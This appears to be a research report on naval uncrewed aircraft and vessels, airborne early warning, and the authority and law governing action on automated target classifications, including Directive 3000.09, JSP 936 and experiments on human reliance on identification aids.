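The first production-standard MQ-25 flew for about two hours on 25 April 2026. The Navy approved low-rate production on 19 May (DVIDS, 2026). In September it awarded Boeing a $562 million contract for three aircraft and early parts for three more, with the first deliveries expected in 2029, according to Seapower's *Navy Awards First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray* (2026). The Navy plans 76 aircraft, including nine for test and development.

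At the end of October, the second aircraft had just reached the Illinois site for final assembly and had no date for its first flight. Apart from the T1 demonstrator, flight testing depended on one aircraft. Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* reported in November that Boeing and the Navy were preparing to send the MQ-25 to a carrier for the first time. The T1 had already been aboard the Bush for deck-handling trials, so this would be the first carrier visit for the production-standard aircraft.

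The schedule leaves little room for problems. The War Zone puts initial service in February 2029, but the Congressional Research Service expects flight tests to continue until the end of fiscal 2029, seven months later. The first production aircraft are not due until 2029, so the Navy may have to equip its first unit partly with test aircraft.

The Pentagon's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned about starting production before completing tests on representative aircraft. If a carrier trial reveals a weak landing gear or an unreliable link, Boeing may have to alter aircraft it has already built. The Navy has reason to accept some of that risk, since delays keep fighters flying as tankers for longer. But repairs and losses would be expensive, as the Pentagon puts the cost at $255.8 million per aircraft, including development.

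### Trials with autonomous wingmen

The Navy also wants *collaborative combat aircraft*, drones that would fly with fighters and take tasks from their pilots. Two recent trials tested parts of this idea. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* describes a flight from Point Mugu, California, on 11 December 2025. Naval Aviation News (2026), the Navy's aviation magazine, covers tests with F-35 pilots in the Joint Simulation Environment, a set of cockpit simulators in Maryland.

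| Element | Point Mugu, December 2025 | F-35 simulator trial |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed aircraft | Two real BQM-177A target drones | Simulated |
| Software flying them | Shield AI's Hivemind, aboard the drones | Simulated aircraft responding to pilots' orders |
| Crewed leader | A virtual F/A-18 | Real pilots in simulated F-35s, using touch-screen tablets |
| Opponents | Two simulated aircraft | Simulated |
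| Published results | The drones responded as tasked; no error rates | None in figures |

At Point Mugu, the virtual F/A-18 sent the two drones commands to defend set patrol areas. When the simulated opponents moved in, the drones responded without an operator steering them. Veronica Wesson, who worked on the project for the Navy, said it was the first time the Navy had flown a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the remote operator's sight. An August flight had tested the basic control laws.

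This is good evidence that the software could fly real jets and react to changing orders, but it is little evidence of how well the drones would do surveillance. The opponents were simulated, so the drones did not have to detect them with real sensors, and presumably their identity was never in doubt. A drone that reacts correctly to a simulated enemy aircraft might react just as promptly to an airliner that its sensors had mislabelled.

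The simulator trial tested the other half of the team. Pilots controlled several drones at once, which matters because a fighter pilot has little attention to spare. Dan Olsen and Stephen Wood proposed a simple way in 2004 to estimate how many robots one person can handle:

number of robots ≈ (time a robot can work alone + time each instruction takes) ÷ time each instruction takes

If a drone can work alone for 90 seconds and each instruction takes 15 seconds, a person who does nothing else can handle seven drones. A pilot who can spend only a third of the time on them can handle about two. If the pilot must also check an uncertain contact for a drone, the instruction takes longer and the number falls further. A simulator is a good place to measure these times, but the Navy has published no such measurements. It planned to add the E-2D Hawkeye to the simulator in fiscal 2026, which would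 let it test whether a Hawkeye controller could direct the drones instead of the pilot.

More drones would also mean more friendly tracks to identify. The BQM-177A normally simulates a sea-skimming anti-ship missile in training, so a combat drone of similar size and speed could closely resemble one as it returned to the ship. An Aegis crew would depend heavily on the drone's transponder and data link to identify it, and the same kinds of identification failed aboard the Gettysburg.

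The Navy has not settled what it wants these aircraft to do. Trevithick reported that in July 2026 it asked industry for designs that could perform any combination of eight missions. One is surveillance, reconnaissance and targeting, and another is anti-submarine warfare. For attack missions, a drone must be able to strike 1,000 nautical miles from the carrier without refuelling, and every design must work with the Navy's existing control systems for carrier drones. The notice was a request for information, and the Navy did not order any aircraft through it. Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics and Northrop Grumman already hold contracts for concept designs.

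A drone at 40,000 ft passes below the horizon of a 50 ft antenna at about 255 nautical miles, only a quarter of the way out. Beyond that point, the carrier needs a satellite or another aircraft to relay its orders. If the relay fails, the drone must turn back, wait or continue on its last instructions. The Navy asked companies how mature their software was for changing tasks in flight and avoiding threats, which suggests it expects the drone to do some of this by itself.

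### Why the MQ-8 did not last

The Navy has already bought one ship-based surveillance drone and largely given it up. The MQ-8 Fire Scout was an uncrewed helicopter that flew mainly from littoral combat ships, small warships that operate near coasts. The larger MQ-8C could fly for up to 12 hours with a 300 lb payload, within 150 nautical miles of its ship. Giba and Forbes report that Fire Scouts tracked vessels for crewed MH-60s to confirm, and freed those helicopters for other jobs.

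But the sensors were inconsistent. In land-based tests, the MQ-8B's radar detected targets at varying rates and misplaced them by varying distances. The MQ-8C's camera depended on the weather and needed another sensor to tell it precisely where to look, so it was helpful for checking a contact but poor at finding one. Testers had also not fully validated either version's launch, landing and data links aboard ships.

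Cost made these limits harder to accept. The Navy had planned to buy 177 aircraft but bought 38, while the estimated cost of the whole programme rose from $2.82 billion to $3.05 billion. The average cost per aircraft therefore rose from about $16 million to about $80 million, partly because development costs were spread over fewer aircraft. Buying more would have lowered the average, but it would not have fixed the sensors or made a slow helicopter on a predictable path less vulnerable. Giba and Forbes give that vulnerability as another reason the Navy lost interest.

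The thesis puts particular emphasis on the crews. The Navy placed Fire Scouts in squadrons that also flew crewed helicopters, and the same people had to qualify on both. When time was short, the two aircraft competed for maintainers and flying hours. The thesis relies on public sources and does not compare squadrons organised in different ways, so it cannot show how much sharing crews mattered. The Navy gave the MQ-25 its own squadrons and pilots, which is at least consistent with the thesis's explanation.

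The thesis predicted that the Navy would move towards smaller, cheaper drones. Naval Aviation News reports that more than a dozen ships already carry ScanEagle or Aerosonde drones, which provide day and night video. Together with land-based aircraft in the same programme, they have flown over a million hours since 2005. A small drone can film a suspicious boat so that a helicopter does not have to, but it cannot replace a Hawkeye's radar.

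### The vessel with the Roosevelt group

The Navy has also begun to add uncrewed vessels to strike groups. In February 2026 Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commands its surface forces in the Pacific, said that a medium uncrewed surface vessel would deploy with the Theodore Roosevelt group later that year. Breaking Defense's *Navy to experiment with tailored force pairing with Theodore Roosevelt deployment* (2026) reports that he wanted to try a different combination with every group. He was describing a plan before the group sailed, so his remarks give no evidence of how the vessel performed. He did not specify its sensors or tasks.

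By the horizon formula, such a vessel with its radar antenna at 50 ft would have the same 13-mile horizon for a sea-skimming missile as a crewed ship. Stationed 50 nautical miles from the carrier, it could give about five or six minutes' warning of a missile passing close by, compared with 80 seconds from the carrier's position. But the circle at that distance is 314 nautical miles around and each vessel covers roughly 26, so covering every direction would take about 12 vessels, while one Hawkeye covers the whole circle and much more.

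Unlike aircraft, an uncrewed vessel can stay out for weeks. It could listen for radio signals, tow a sonar or watch a strait while the aircraft work elsewhere. Someone would have to monitor its data, and a ship would have to retrieve it if it broke down. A small group might end up escorting the vessel rather than using it as a scout.

### Britain's early warning without Hawkeyes

Britain's two carriers have ramps instead of catapults, so they cannot launch a Hawkeye. They rely on Crowsnest, a radar fitted to Merlin helicopters in a dome that swings down below the aircraft. The Royal Navy declared Crowsnest ready for initial service in 2023, after years of delay.

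As a radar platform, a helicopter is limited because it flies lower than the Hawkeye and has less endurance. From 10,000 ft, the horizon for a sea-skimming missile is about 128 nautical miles, which gives nearly 13 minutes' warning instead of the Hawkeye's 20. If each helicopter can spend three hours on station, continuous cover takes eight flights a day. Britain took three Crowsnest helicopters on its 2021 carrier deployment, so each would have had to fly almost three times a day to provide that cover, which is more than crews and maintainers could keep up for long.

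At the end of 2025, Britain planned to retire Crowsnest at the end of 2029 and replace it with an uncrewed aircraft, but the Ministry of Defence had not announced an order for one. In November 2023 a General Atomics Mojave, a drone built for short runways, took off from and landed on HMS Prince of Wales without a catapult or arresting wires. In 2025 General Atomics and Saab announced an early-warning radar for the related MQ-9B. These steps make the plan credible, but the Mojave carried no such radar, and Britain has only a few years to buy an aircraft, fit a radar and train crews. If the replacement is late, Britain would have to extend Crowsnest or sail without its own airborne early warning.

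A drone would also separate the radar from the people who use it. In a Crowsnest helicopter, observers sit beside the radar, interpret its picture and direct fighters by radio. With an uncrewed aircraft, the Royal Navy could seat them in the carrier, in an escort or ashore. The carrier is the natural choice because they could speak directly to the air defence team, and to the pilots before a flight. They would also no longer have to stop work when a helicopter ran short of fuel. Working ashore would free cabins and allow longer shifts, but the group's warning would then depend on a satellite link.

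How much they could do from there depends on what the drone sends. The table gives rough data rates for a hypothetical radar that takes ten seconds to scan a full circle and uses 5 MHz of bandwidth. The rates are based on 16 bits per number and Bath's counts of six numbers per measurement and 33 per track.

| What the drone sends | Rough data rate | What the distant operators could do |
|---|---|---|
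| Raw radar samples | 160 megabits a second per receiver channel | Reprocess everything and look for faint echoes |
| 5,000 detections per scan | 48 kilobits a second | Check how the software formed a track, or build their own |
| 500 finished tracks per scan | 26 kilobits a second | Use the picture, with little means of questioning it |
| One voice channel to the fighters | About 16 kilobits a second | Direct an interception |

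Raw samples need more than 3,000 times the link capacity of detections, so the drone would almost certainly process its radar data on board. Detections need only about twice the capacity of tracks in this example, and would let operators check the data behind a doubtful symbol. The link would also have to carry IFF replies, the radar's status, and commands to move the aircraft or concentrate the beam on one sector.

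Fighter control depends more on a reliable connection than a fast one. A controller aboard the carrier could speak to distant fighters through a radio in the drone. Even if the link ran through a high-orbit satellite, a question and its answer would take only about half a second longer, during which a fighter at 480 knots flies about 120 metres. That delay is tolerable when a controller is giving headings. Losing the connection during an interception is more serious, because the pilot may then have to identify the contact alone.

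A ship that is staying silent to remain hidden can receive the drone's tracks, but its controllers cannot steer the drone's radar or talk to pilots without sending a signal that an enemy might detect. For these periods, the drone would need instructions beforehand on where to patrol, which sectors to search and which tracks to broadcast directly to the fighters. A helicopter crew can make these decisions in flight, and can keep directing fighters if it loses its connection to the ship.

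## Who may act on a machine's classification

Suppose a Triton drone is watching shipping 200 nautical miles from a carrier. One vessel broadcasts that it is a fishing boat, but the drone's receivers pick up a military radar from the same direction, and software labels the vessel "probable hostile". If the vessel carries missiles with a range of 100 nautical miles and heads for the carrier at 20 knots, the carrier will be within their range in about five hours. Several people will make decisions about the vessel in that time, and their authority comes from different documents.

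| Step | Who normally decides | Where the authority comes from | What software can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retask the drone | The fleet or theater command that controls it; the strike group can only ask | *JP 3-32* and that command's tasking orders | Plan the route and point the sensors |
| Accept the label | The watchstander who maintains the surface picture | The group's standing orders | Propose a label, or enter one under an approved rule |
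| Change the identity | The warfare commander to whom the admiral has delegated identification | The group's standing orders; for aircraft, also the region's air defense plan | Apply approved rules |
| Order a closer look | The surface warfare commander, unless the admiral objects | *JP 3-32* and the group's standing orders | Suggest the nearest suitable aircraft |
| Engage | A ship's captain in self-defense; otherwise the commander to whom the rules of engagement give the decision | Rules of engagement, within the law of armed conflict | Depends on the weapon and its mode, under Directive 3000.09 |

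The Navy does not publish a strike group's standing orders, so the rows on labels and identities describe usual practice.

The standard identities that American and NATO forces give to tracks include unknown, suspect and hostile, but not "probable hostile", so a watchstander or an approved rule has to translate that label into one of them. "Suspect" would usually lead to a closer look, while "hostile" would lead other ships to prepare to fight the vessel, although the label alone does not authorize anyone to fire.

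*Trustable AI*, by Dorton and Harper, describes a wrong classification that was passed on quickly aboard an American carrier off Virginia. The software classified each track as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. A junior watchstander who did not know this reported an aerial threat to the tactical action officer, who nearly sent the crew to battle stations before realising that the threat could not be there. The watchstander was allowed to make the report but had no way to judge it. Regaining the officer's trust took nearly half the deployment.

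The easiest way to check the vessel in the example is to look again with the Triton's camera, but the surface warfare commander has to ask another command to do that. A fighter on alert could reach the vessel in about 25 minutes at 480 knots, and the surface warfare commander can send one without asking.

The group's authority to attack depends partly on whether it is at war. In an armed conflict, an enemy warship is generally a lawful target even if it is sailing away. Outside armed conflict, American standing rules of engagement allow force in self-defense against a hostile act or a demonstrated intent to use force imminently. A false broadcast and a military radar are suspicious, but they don't establish either.

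### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on weapons that can choose targets is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. Under its definitions, an *autonomous* weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can stop it. A *semi-autonomous* system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected.

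A particular flotilla counts as a specific group, but a type of vessel does not. An officer who picks out a suspicious vessel and fires a homing missile at it is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the officer instead sends a weapon to attack anything in an area that emits a certain radar signal, the weapon is autonomous, even though a person chose the signal and the area.

Designers of both kinds of system must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the directive's glossary does not define. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text. Flexible wording can be justified, because a captain can give far more thought to a distant vessel than to a missile 80 seconds away. But because the directive states no minimum, it is hard to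 show that a particular design falls short.

Other requirements are more concrete. Testing must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request operator input. Operators must get "transparent feedback on system status", which the Gettysburg's watch lacked when the ship's IFF was failing.

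Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before entering service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second time. These officials check the legal review, the test plans or results, the training and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in use. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms or intended targets requires a new review.

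The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative text from the U.S. Congress, sets out a duty to report such waivers.

The review may rarely have happened. In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had needed the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Officials have since given less specific answers. Either the Pentagon was developing few autonomous weapons or most of them fell under the directive's exceptions. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to advise programmes, but no major new limits.

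### The exception for defending ships

Supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships do not need the senior review if an operator can intervene, the targets are "materiel", and the purpose is local defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The Auto-Special mode on Aegis ships meets these conditions when a crew uses it against incoming missiles. The exception also covers networked defense, so another ship or a Hawkeye may supply the data.

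The vessel in the example does not fall under the exception, because it has not attacked and the group has hours to decide. If it launched missiles, the exception would allow Aegis to engage the missiles automatically, but not to fire automatically at the vessel.

The directive takes the meaning of "materiel" from the Pentagon's dictionary, whose definition has long included ships and aircraft, with or without people aboard. The word therefore does not clearly limit the exception to missiles and drones, so protecting a passing airliner depends on how the crew writes and activates the firing rule.

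A separate exception covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Its text does not mention time-critical or saturation attacks, so an uncrewed vessel travelling with a carrier could qualify on looser terms than the carrier itself. The exceptions remove the senior review, but the requirements for testing and human judgment still apply.

### Software that only advises

Whether the directive covers a classifier that does not fire weapons depends largely on where the classifier runs. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. It therefore does not cover the classifier on the Triton, which is unarmed, and it probably does not cover similar software in an intelligence center ashore.

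The P-8A, however, is armed. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes systems that use autonomy to identify potential targets or cue them to operators. A classifier that is part of the P-8A's weapon system therefore has to meet the requirements for testing and displays, though it needs no senior review as long as an operator selects the targets. The same software could fall under the directive on only one of the two aircraft, even if it gave the same vessel the same label from both.

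The 2023 text explicitly excludes unarmed platforms, so it is hard to read it as covering the Triton's software, though one could argue that the software becomes part of a weapon system when a ship cannot aim a long-range missile without the target track the drone supplies. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes changing the definition so that software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets counts as a weapon system itself.

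The word "intended" causes a related problem. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons that can act autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict how people use them. A commander could therefore change what such a weapon does in practice by changing an order, without changing the software. The directive forbids combatant commanders to do this without the required approval, but the rule works only if someone recognises that the use has changed.

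An advisory classifier outside the directive still comes under the Pentagon's general AI policy. In 2020 the department adopted ethical principles under which AI should be traceable, reliable and possible to switch off. In 2021 it added six tenets for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. The official who directed a Government Accountability Office review told KJZZ that the tenets came in a memo and are not binding in the way an instruction is (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

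The review surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets or process surveillance. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent all 300. But monitoring is important for a ship classifier because its accuracy changes with the weather and the traffic. The office that teaches these guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

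### American policy in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was 3 September. No new text appears to have become public by early December, so the Pentagon may have missed the deadline or may have updated the directive without releasing it.

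A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. The Senate's draft defense bill would write human judgment and some of the directive's testing rules into law. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the bill does not spell out what that judgment would look like. The existing ambiguity would therefore remain in the law.

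The Pentagon has also revised its doctrine on choosing targets. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished April 2026 text, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the text, humans currently initiate actions, but the future may bring "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The text also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but it does not provide those guidelines. This material comes from a chapter about the future and gives no strike group new authority to fire.

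A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Aegis can do both in its Auto-Special mode, so the statement is accurate only if "AI" excludes older software that follows human-written rules. That distinction matters little to someone defending against a missile or mistaken for one.

Other policies make approval faster. On 28 September Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone systems (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). In it he tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and asks lawyers to finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review, although a sensor that mislabels an airliner can contribute to the same accident as a faulty weapon. The memo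 does not change the rules on operational use.

The Pentagon also wants control over the limits that software companies set. A policy described in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* requires vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). If vendors cannot restrict military use, only the law and the Pentagon's own policies will limit it.

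### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. A Joint Service Publication is an internal rulebook for the armed forces and the ministry. This one covers AI across defence, not only in weapons, so it applies to an advisory classifier even aboard an unarmed aircraft. The American directive, by contrast, does not cover the Triton's software.

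JSP 936 puts into practice five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Teams must assess and manage ethical risks throughout a system's life, and senior officers are responsible for AI within their organisations. These requirements would apply to the acoustic algorithms that Britain plans to fly on its P-8As, and the teams responsible would need to set out what operators must understand about them.

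Britain's policy on weapons requires "context-appropriate human involvement". *The Standard We Have Not Yet Chosen*, an Australian Army article on The Cove, compares the wording that Australia's partners use, including the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". The British and American wordings both let the amount of human control depend on the circumstances. British officials have a wider set of systems to assess, but they do not routinely publish their assessments, so outsiders cannot tell whether the wider scope leads to better software.

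A British frigate escorting an American carrier would see American tracks on its displays, but its captain would still act under the UK's rules of engagement and legal obligations. Accepting an ally's classification of a track does not transfer responsibility for a shot to the ally.

### The duty to verify a target

The law of armed conflict applies to the decision to attack whether or not a policy covers the software. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one.

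Britain has ratified the protocol. The United States has not, though its military accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The protocol's detailed rules mainly concern attacks that affect people and objects on land. The *San Remo Manual* (1994), in which legal experts restated the law of war at sea, contains a similar duty for naval attacks. The manual is not a treaty, but navies use it widely.

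Britain understands "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including military ones, so the duty grows with the time and means available. For the vessel 200 nautical miles away, the group can ask for a better image, check the ship's past movements and send a fighter, so attacking on the label alone would be very hard to defend. A captain with 80 seconds may have only the contact's speed, path and IFF response. Lawyers judge the decision on the information reasonably available at the time, and an honest mistake is not automatically a violation.

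An attack is not unlawful merely because the commander relied on software he or she could not inspect. Commanders have long relied on radars they could not repair and analysts they never met. The law does not specify how much a commander must understand about a classifier, but a reasonable reading is that knowing its code matters less than knowing whether it has been tested on this kind of vessel in these conditions, whether it is working now, and whether the label rests on a radar image or only on a bearing that might belong to another ship. If nobody can answer these questions, the commander has more reason to seek other evidence.

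The answers may also have to come from another organisation, because the officer on the carrier might not know that the Triton's image was blurred or that its software had changed since its last test. A commander who could have asked, and had hours to do so, but simply trusted the display has not done everything feasible.

This duty protects civilians, not friendly forces, so it would be hard to apply to the Gettysburg's shots at American jets, although better verification would have protected both.

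### How the Army and the Navy supervise similar machines

Written rules leave a service much freedom in how its people use a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Aegis with Patriot, the Army's ground-based air and missile defense system. Patriot can classify tracks by itself and has firing modes much like those of Aegis, including one in which it fires unless someone stops it.

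The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, because a crew facing a ballistic missile has very little time. Critics said the training relied on rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgment. The Navy, by contrast, has several qualified sailors help identify an air track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, there were nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days that Patriot might have been expected to counter, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have produced 41 false targets alongside the nine real ones. Its default suited heavy missile attack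 and was dangerous when the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

Requiring a person's approval did not solve this. In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator approved an engagement against a wrongly identified track. Breaking Defense noted that the F/A-18 was lost after the Army had introduced measures to put people firmly in control. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded in a 2017 report for CNAS, a Washington research organisation, that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

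The Navy's approach has failed too. Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes shootdown as a case of bias against the automation. The evidence from the official inquiry only weakly supports that reading, since nobody aboard is known to have read the correct altitude and rejected it.

Kahn and colleagues also quote a 1991 Navy training manual as a sign of healthy scepticism, because it warns that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning. But the manual goes on to say that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Even sailors who knew the equipment was unreliable were therefore instructed to treat the lack of a correct reply as evidence of an enemy. Similar reasoning failed aboard the Gettysburg 33 years later, whether or not the manual was still in use.

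The accidents are too few and the missions too different for the comparison to show which service has the safer approach. *Machine Failing* (2024) explains both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns differently, as the result of a disconnect between the people who use military software and those who develop it. In an earlier Patriot failure, specialists knew that the system lost precision when it ran for a long time, and they had written a correction. They gave the correction low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long without a restart, a problem that a rule on who approves a launch would not have fixed.

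### How much control to require

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants binding international limits on autonomous weapons. In 2021 it proposed banning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. It would restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and scale, and require supervision that allows people to intervene in time. These rules would make words like "appropriate" more specific. They would matter most for a weapon sent to search for vessels by itself. Most of them would not apply in the Triton example, because a person selects the target. However, the ICRC has also urged armed forces to preserve human judgment when they use software to support decisions.

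Supporters of faster delegation argue that human approval can take too long. If eight missiles cross the horizon together 80 seconds from the ship, an officer who takes ten seconds to approve each shot will approve the last one as the missiles arrive. The April doctrine claims more broadly that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. The case for delegation is strong for the missiles, and Directive 3000.09 already provides for them. It is much weaker for a vessel five hours away. A staff with 50 such contacts might not manage to check them all, but this is a reason to automate the sorting of contacts before automating attacks on them.

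Other critics doubt that a formal right to approve achieves much. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that systems that reduce mental work also encourage people to hand over their judgment. The number of approvals matters less than the evidence behind them. Suppose one "probable hostile" label in five is wrong. If a watchstander, a warfare commander and an admiral all approve each label because it is on the display, the group acts wrongly on one in five. If a fighter crew looks at each vessel and catches nine errors in ten, the group acts wrongly on one in 50.

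The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that the remedy has to come before a weapon enters service, because the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by then. The group wants certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. This would force manufacturers to disclose when their systems are likely to fail, which the makers of the classifiers on the P-8A and the MH-60R have not done publicly. Certification would also take time, which is a risk according to the September memo, and it could not catch a fault that develops later at sea.

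A strike group can decide what people may do on the basis of a label, even though it cannot redesign the software. If a vessel's classification rests on one off-board source, standing orders could keep the vessel at "suspect" until a camera, a second sensor or a fighter crew confirms the classification. Contacts already within missile range would be exempt. In the example, confirmation would take a 25-minute flight out of five hours.

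## Experiments on people checking automated classifications

Requiring someone to confirm an automated classification before acting on it helps only if they notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested how well people do this, but mostly with student volunteers at simple simulators, so the results cannot give an error rate for a carrier's watch team. They do show some of the reasons people follow a machine too readily or ignore it, and they allow a rough comparison of the remedies.

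### Sensitivity and threshold

A watchstander who calls every contact hostile will catch every threat, so the number of threats someone catches is a poor measure of how well that person can tell threats from harmless traffic. Signal detection theory, which grew out of early work on radar, provides a way to measure this ability separately from the person's tendency to call contacts hostile.

The theory reduces the evidence about each contact to one number, which rises with how threatening the contact looks. Threats score higher on average than harmless contacts, but both vary, so some airliners look more threatening than some attackers. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The *threshold* is the value above which the observer calls a contact a threat.

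Researchers estimate both from the hit rate, which is the share of threats the observer flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless contacts the observer flags:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here d′ is the sensitivity, c is the threshold measured from the midpoint between the two averages, and z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. An observer who flags 84 percent of threats and 16 percent of harmless contacts has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. A second observer, who flags 93 percent of threats and 31 percent of harmless contacts, also has a d′ of 2 but a c of −0.5, and catches more threats only because of this lower threshold.

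The best threshold depends on how common threats are and what each kind of error costs. If correct decisions cost nothing, the observer should flag a contact when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a threat as from a harmless contact:

β = (share harmless ÷ share that are threats) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The table applies this to an observer with a d′ of 2. The costs are invented.

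| Threats among contacts | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best β | Threats caught | Harmless contacts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 4.95 | 58% | 4% |
| 1 in 5 | 20 | 0.2 | 96% | 42% |
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 0.2 | 96% | 42% |

In the first row, even the best decision rule misses 42 percent of threats, because there are 99 harmless contacts for each threat. The threshold should fall if threats become more common or if false alarms do less harm. A false alarm that sends a fighter to look uses some fuel, while one that launches a missile may kill a friendly crew. An officer should therefore need much less evidence to send a fighter to look at a contact than to fire on it.

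Expecting an attack also lowers the threshold, which is reasonable if the expectation is right. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), the final report of a Canadian defence research project, describes an experiment on this in which 28 military reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether each soldier they met was an enemy. Before some blocks of 12 encounters, the instructions warned of a general threat.

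After a warning, the reservists reported more enemies. They did not identify significantly more of the real ones, but they made slightly more false alarms, a difference Bryant calls marginal. A lower threshold for reporting an enemy should raise both correct identifications and false alarms, and with so few encounters the experiment could easily have missed a small rise in correct identifications. The result is still worrying given the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, whose crews had much stronger reasons to expect an attack than a paragraph of instructions.

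### Following an identification aid

The same Canadian project studied an aid that works like a small IFF set. A device on a soldier's rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. As with a silent aircraft, a missing reply does not prove the target is an enemy.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands used signal detection theory to measure how far people relied on this aid. They calculated where the threshold ought to be after each response from the aid and compared it with where participants put it. Counting how often someone agrees with an aid is a misleading measure of reliance, because the person may have looked at the target and reached the same answer.

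If half of all targets are enemies and both errors are equally bad, the best β without an aid is 1. If 80 percent of the targets that give no reply are enemies, the best β after a silence is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. People rely on the aid too little if their threshold hardly moves after a silence, and too much if they shoot at every silent target, however friendly it looks.

Participants found it hard to estimate the aid's reliability. Those who believed it was more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more, but the direct connection between belief and reliance was weak. This fits Lee and See's widely used review, *Trust in automation* (2004), which describes trust as linking people's beliefs about a machine to their intention to rely on it. When the researchers told participants the true reliability, trust and reliance became more appropriate. Bryant reports the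 direction of these effects but not their size.

A second experiment varied how the aid was switched on and how it displayed its answers. This affected how much people said they trusted the aid, but generally not how they used it. Trust questionnaires are therefore a poor substitute for watching what operators do.

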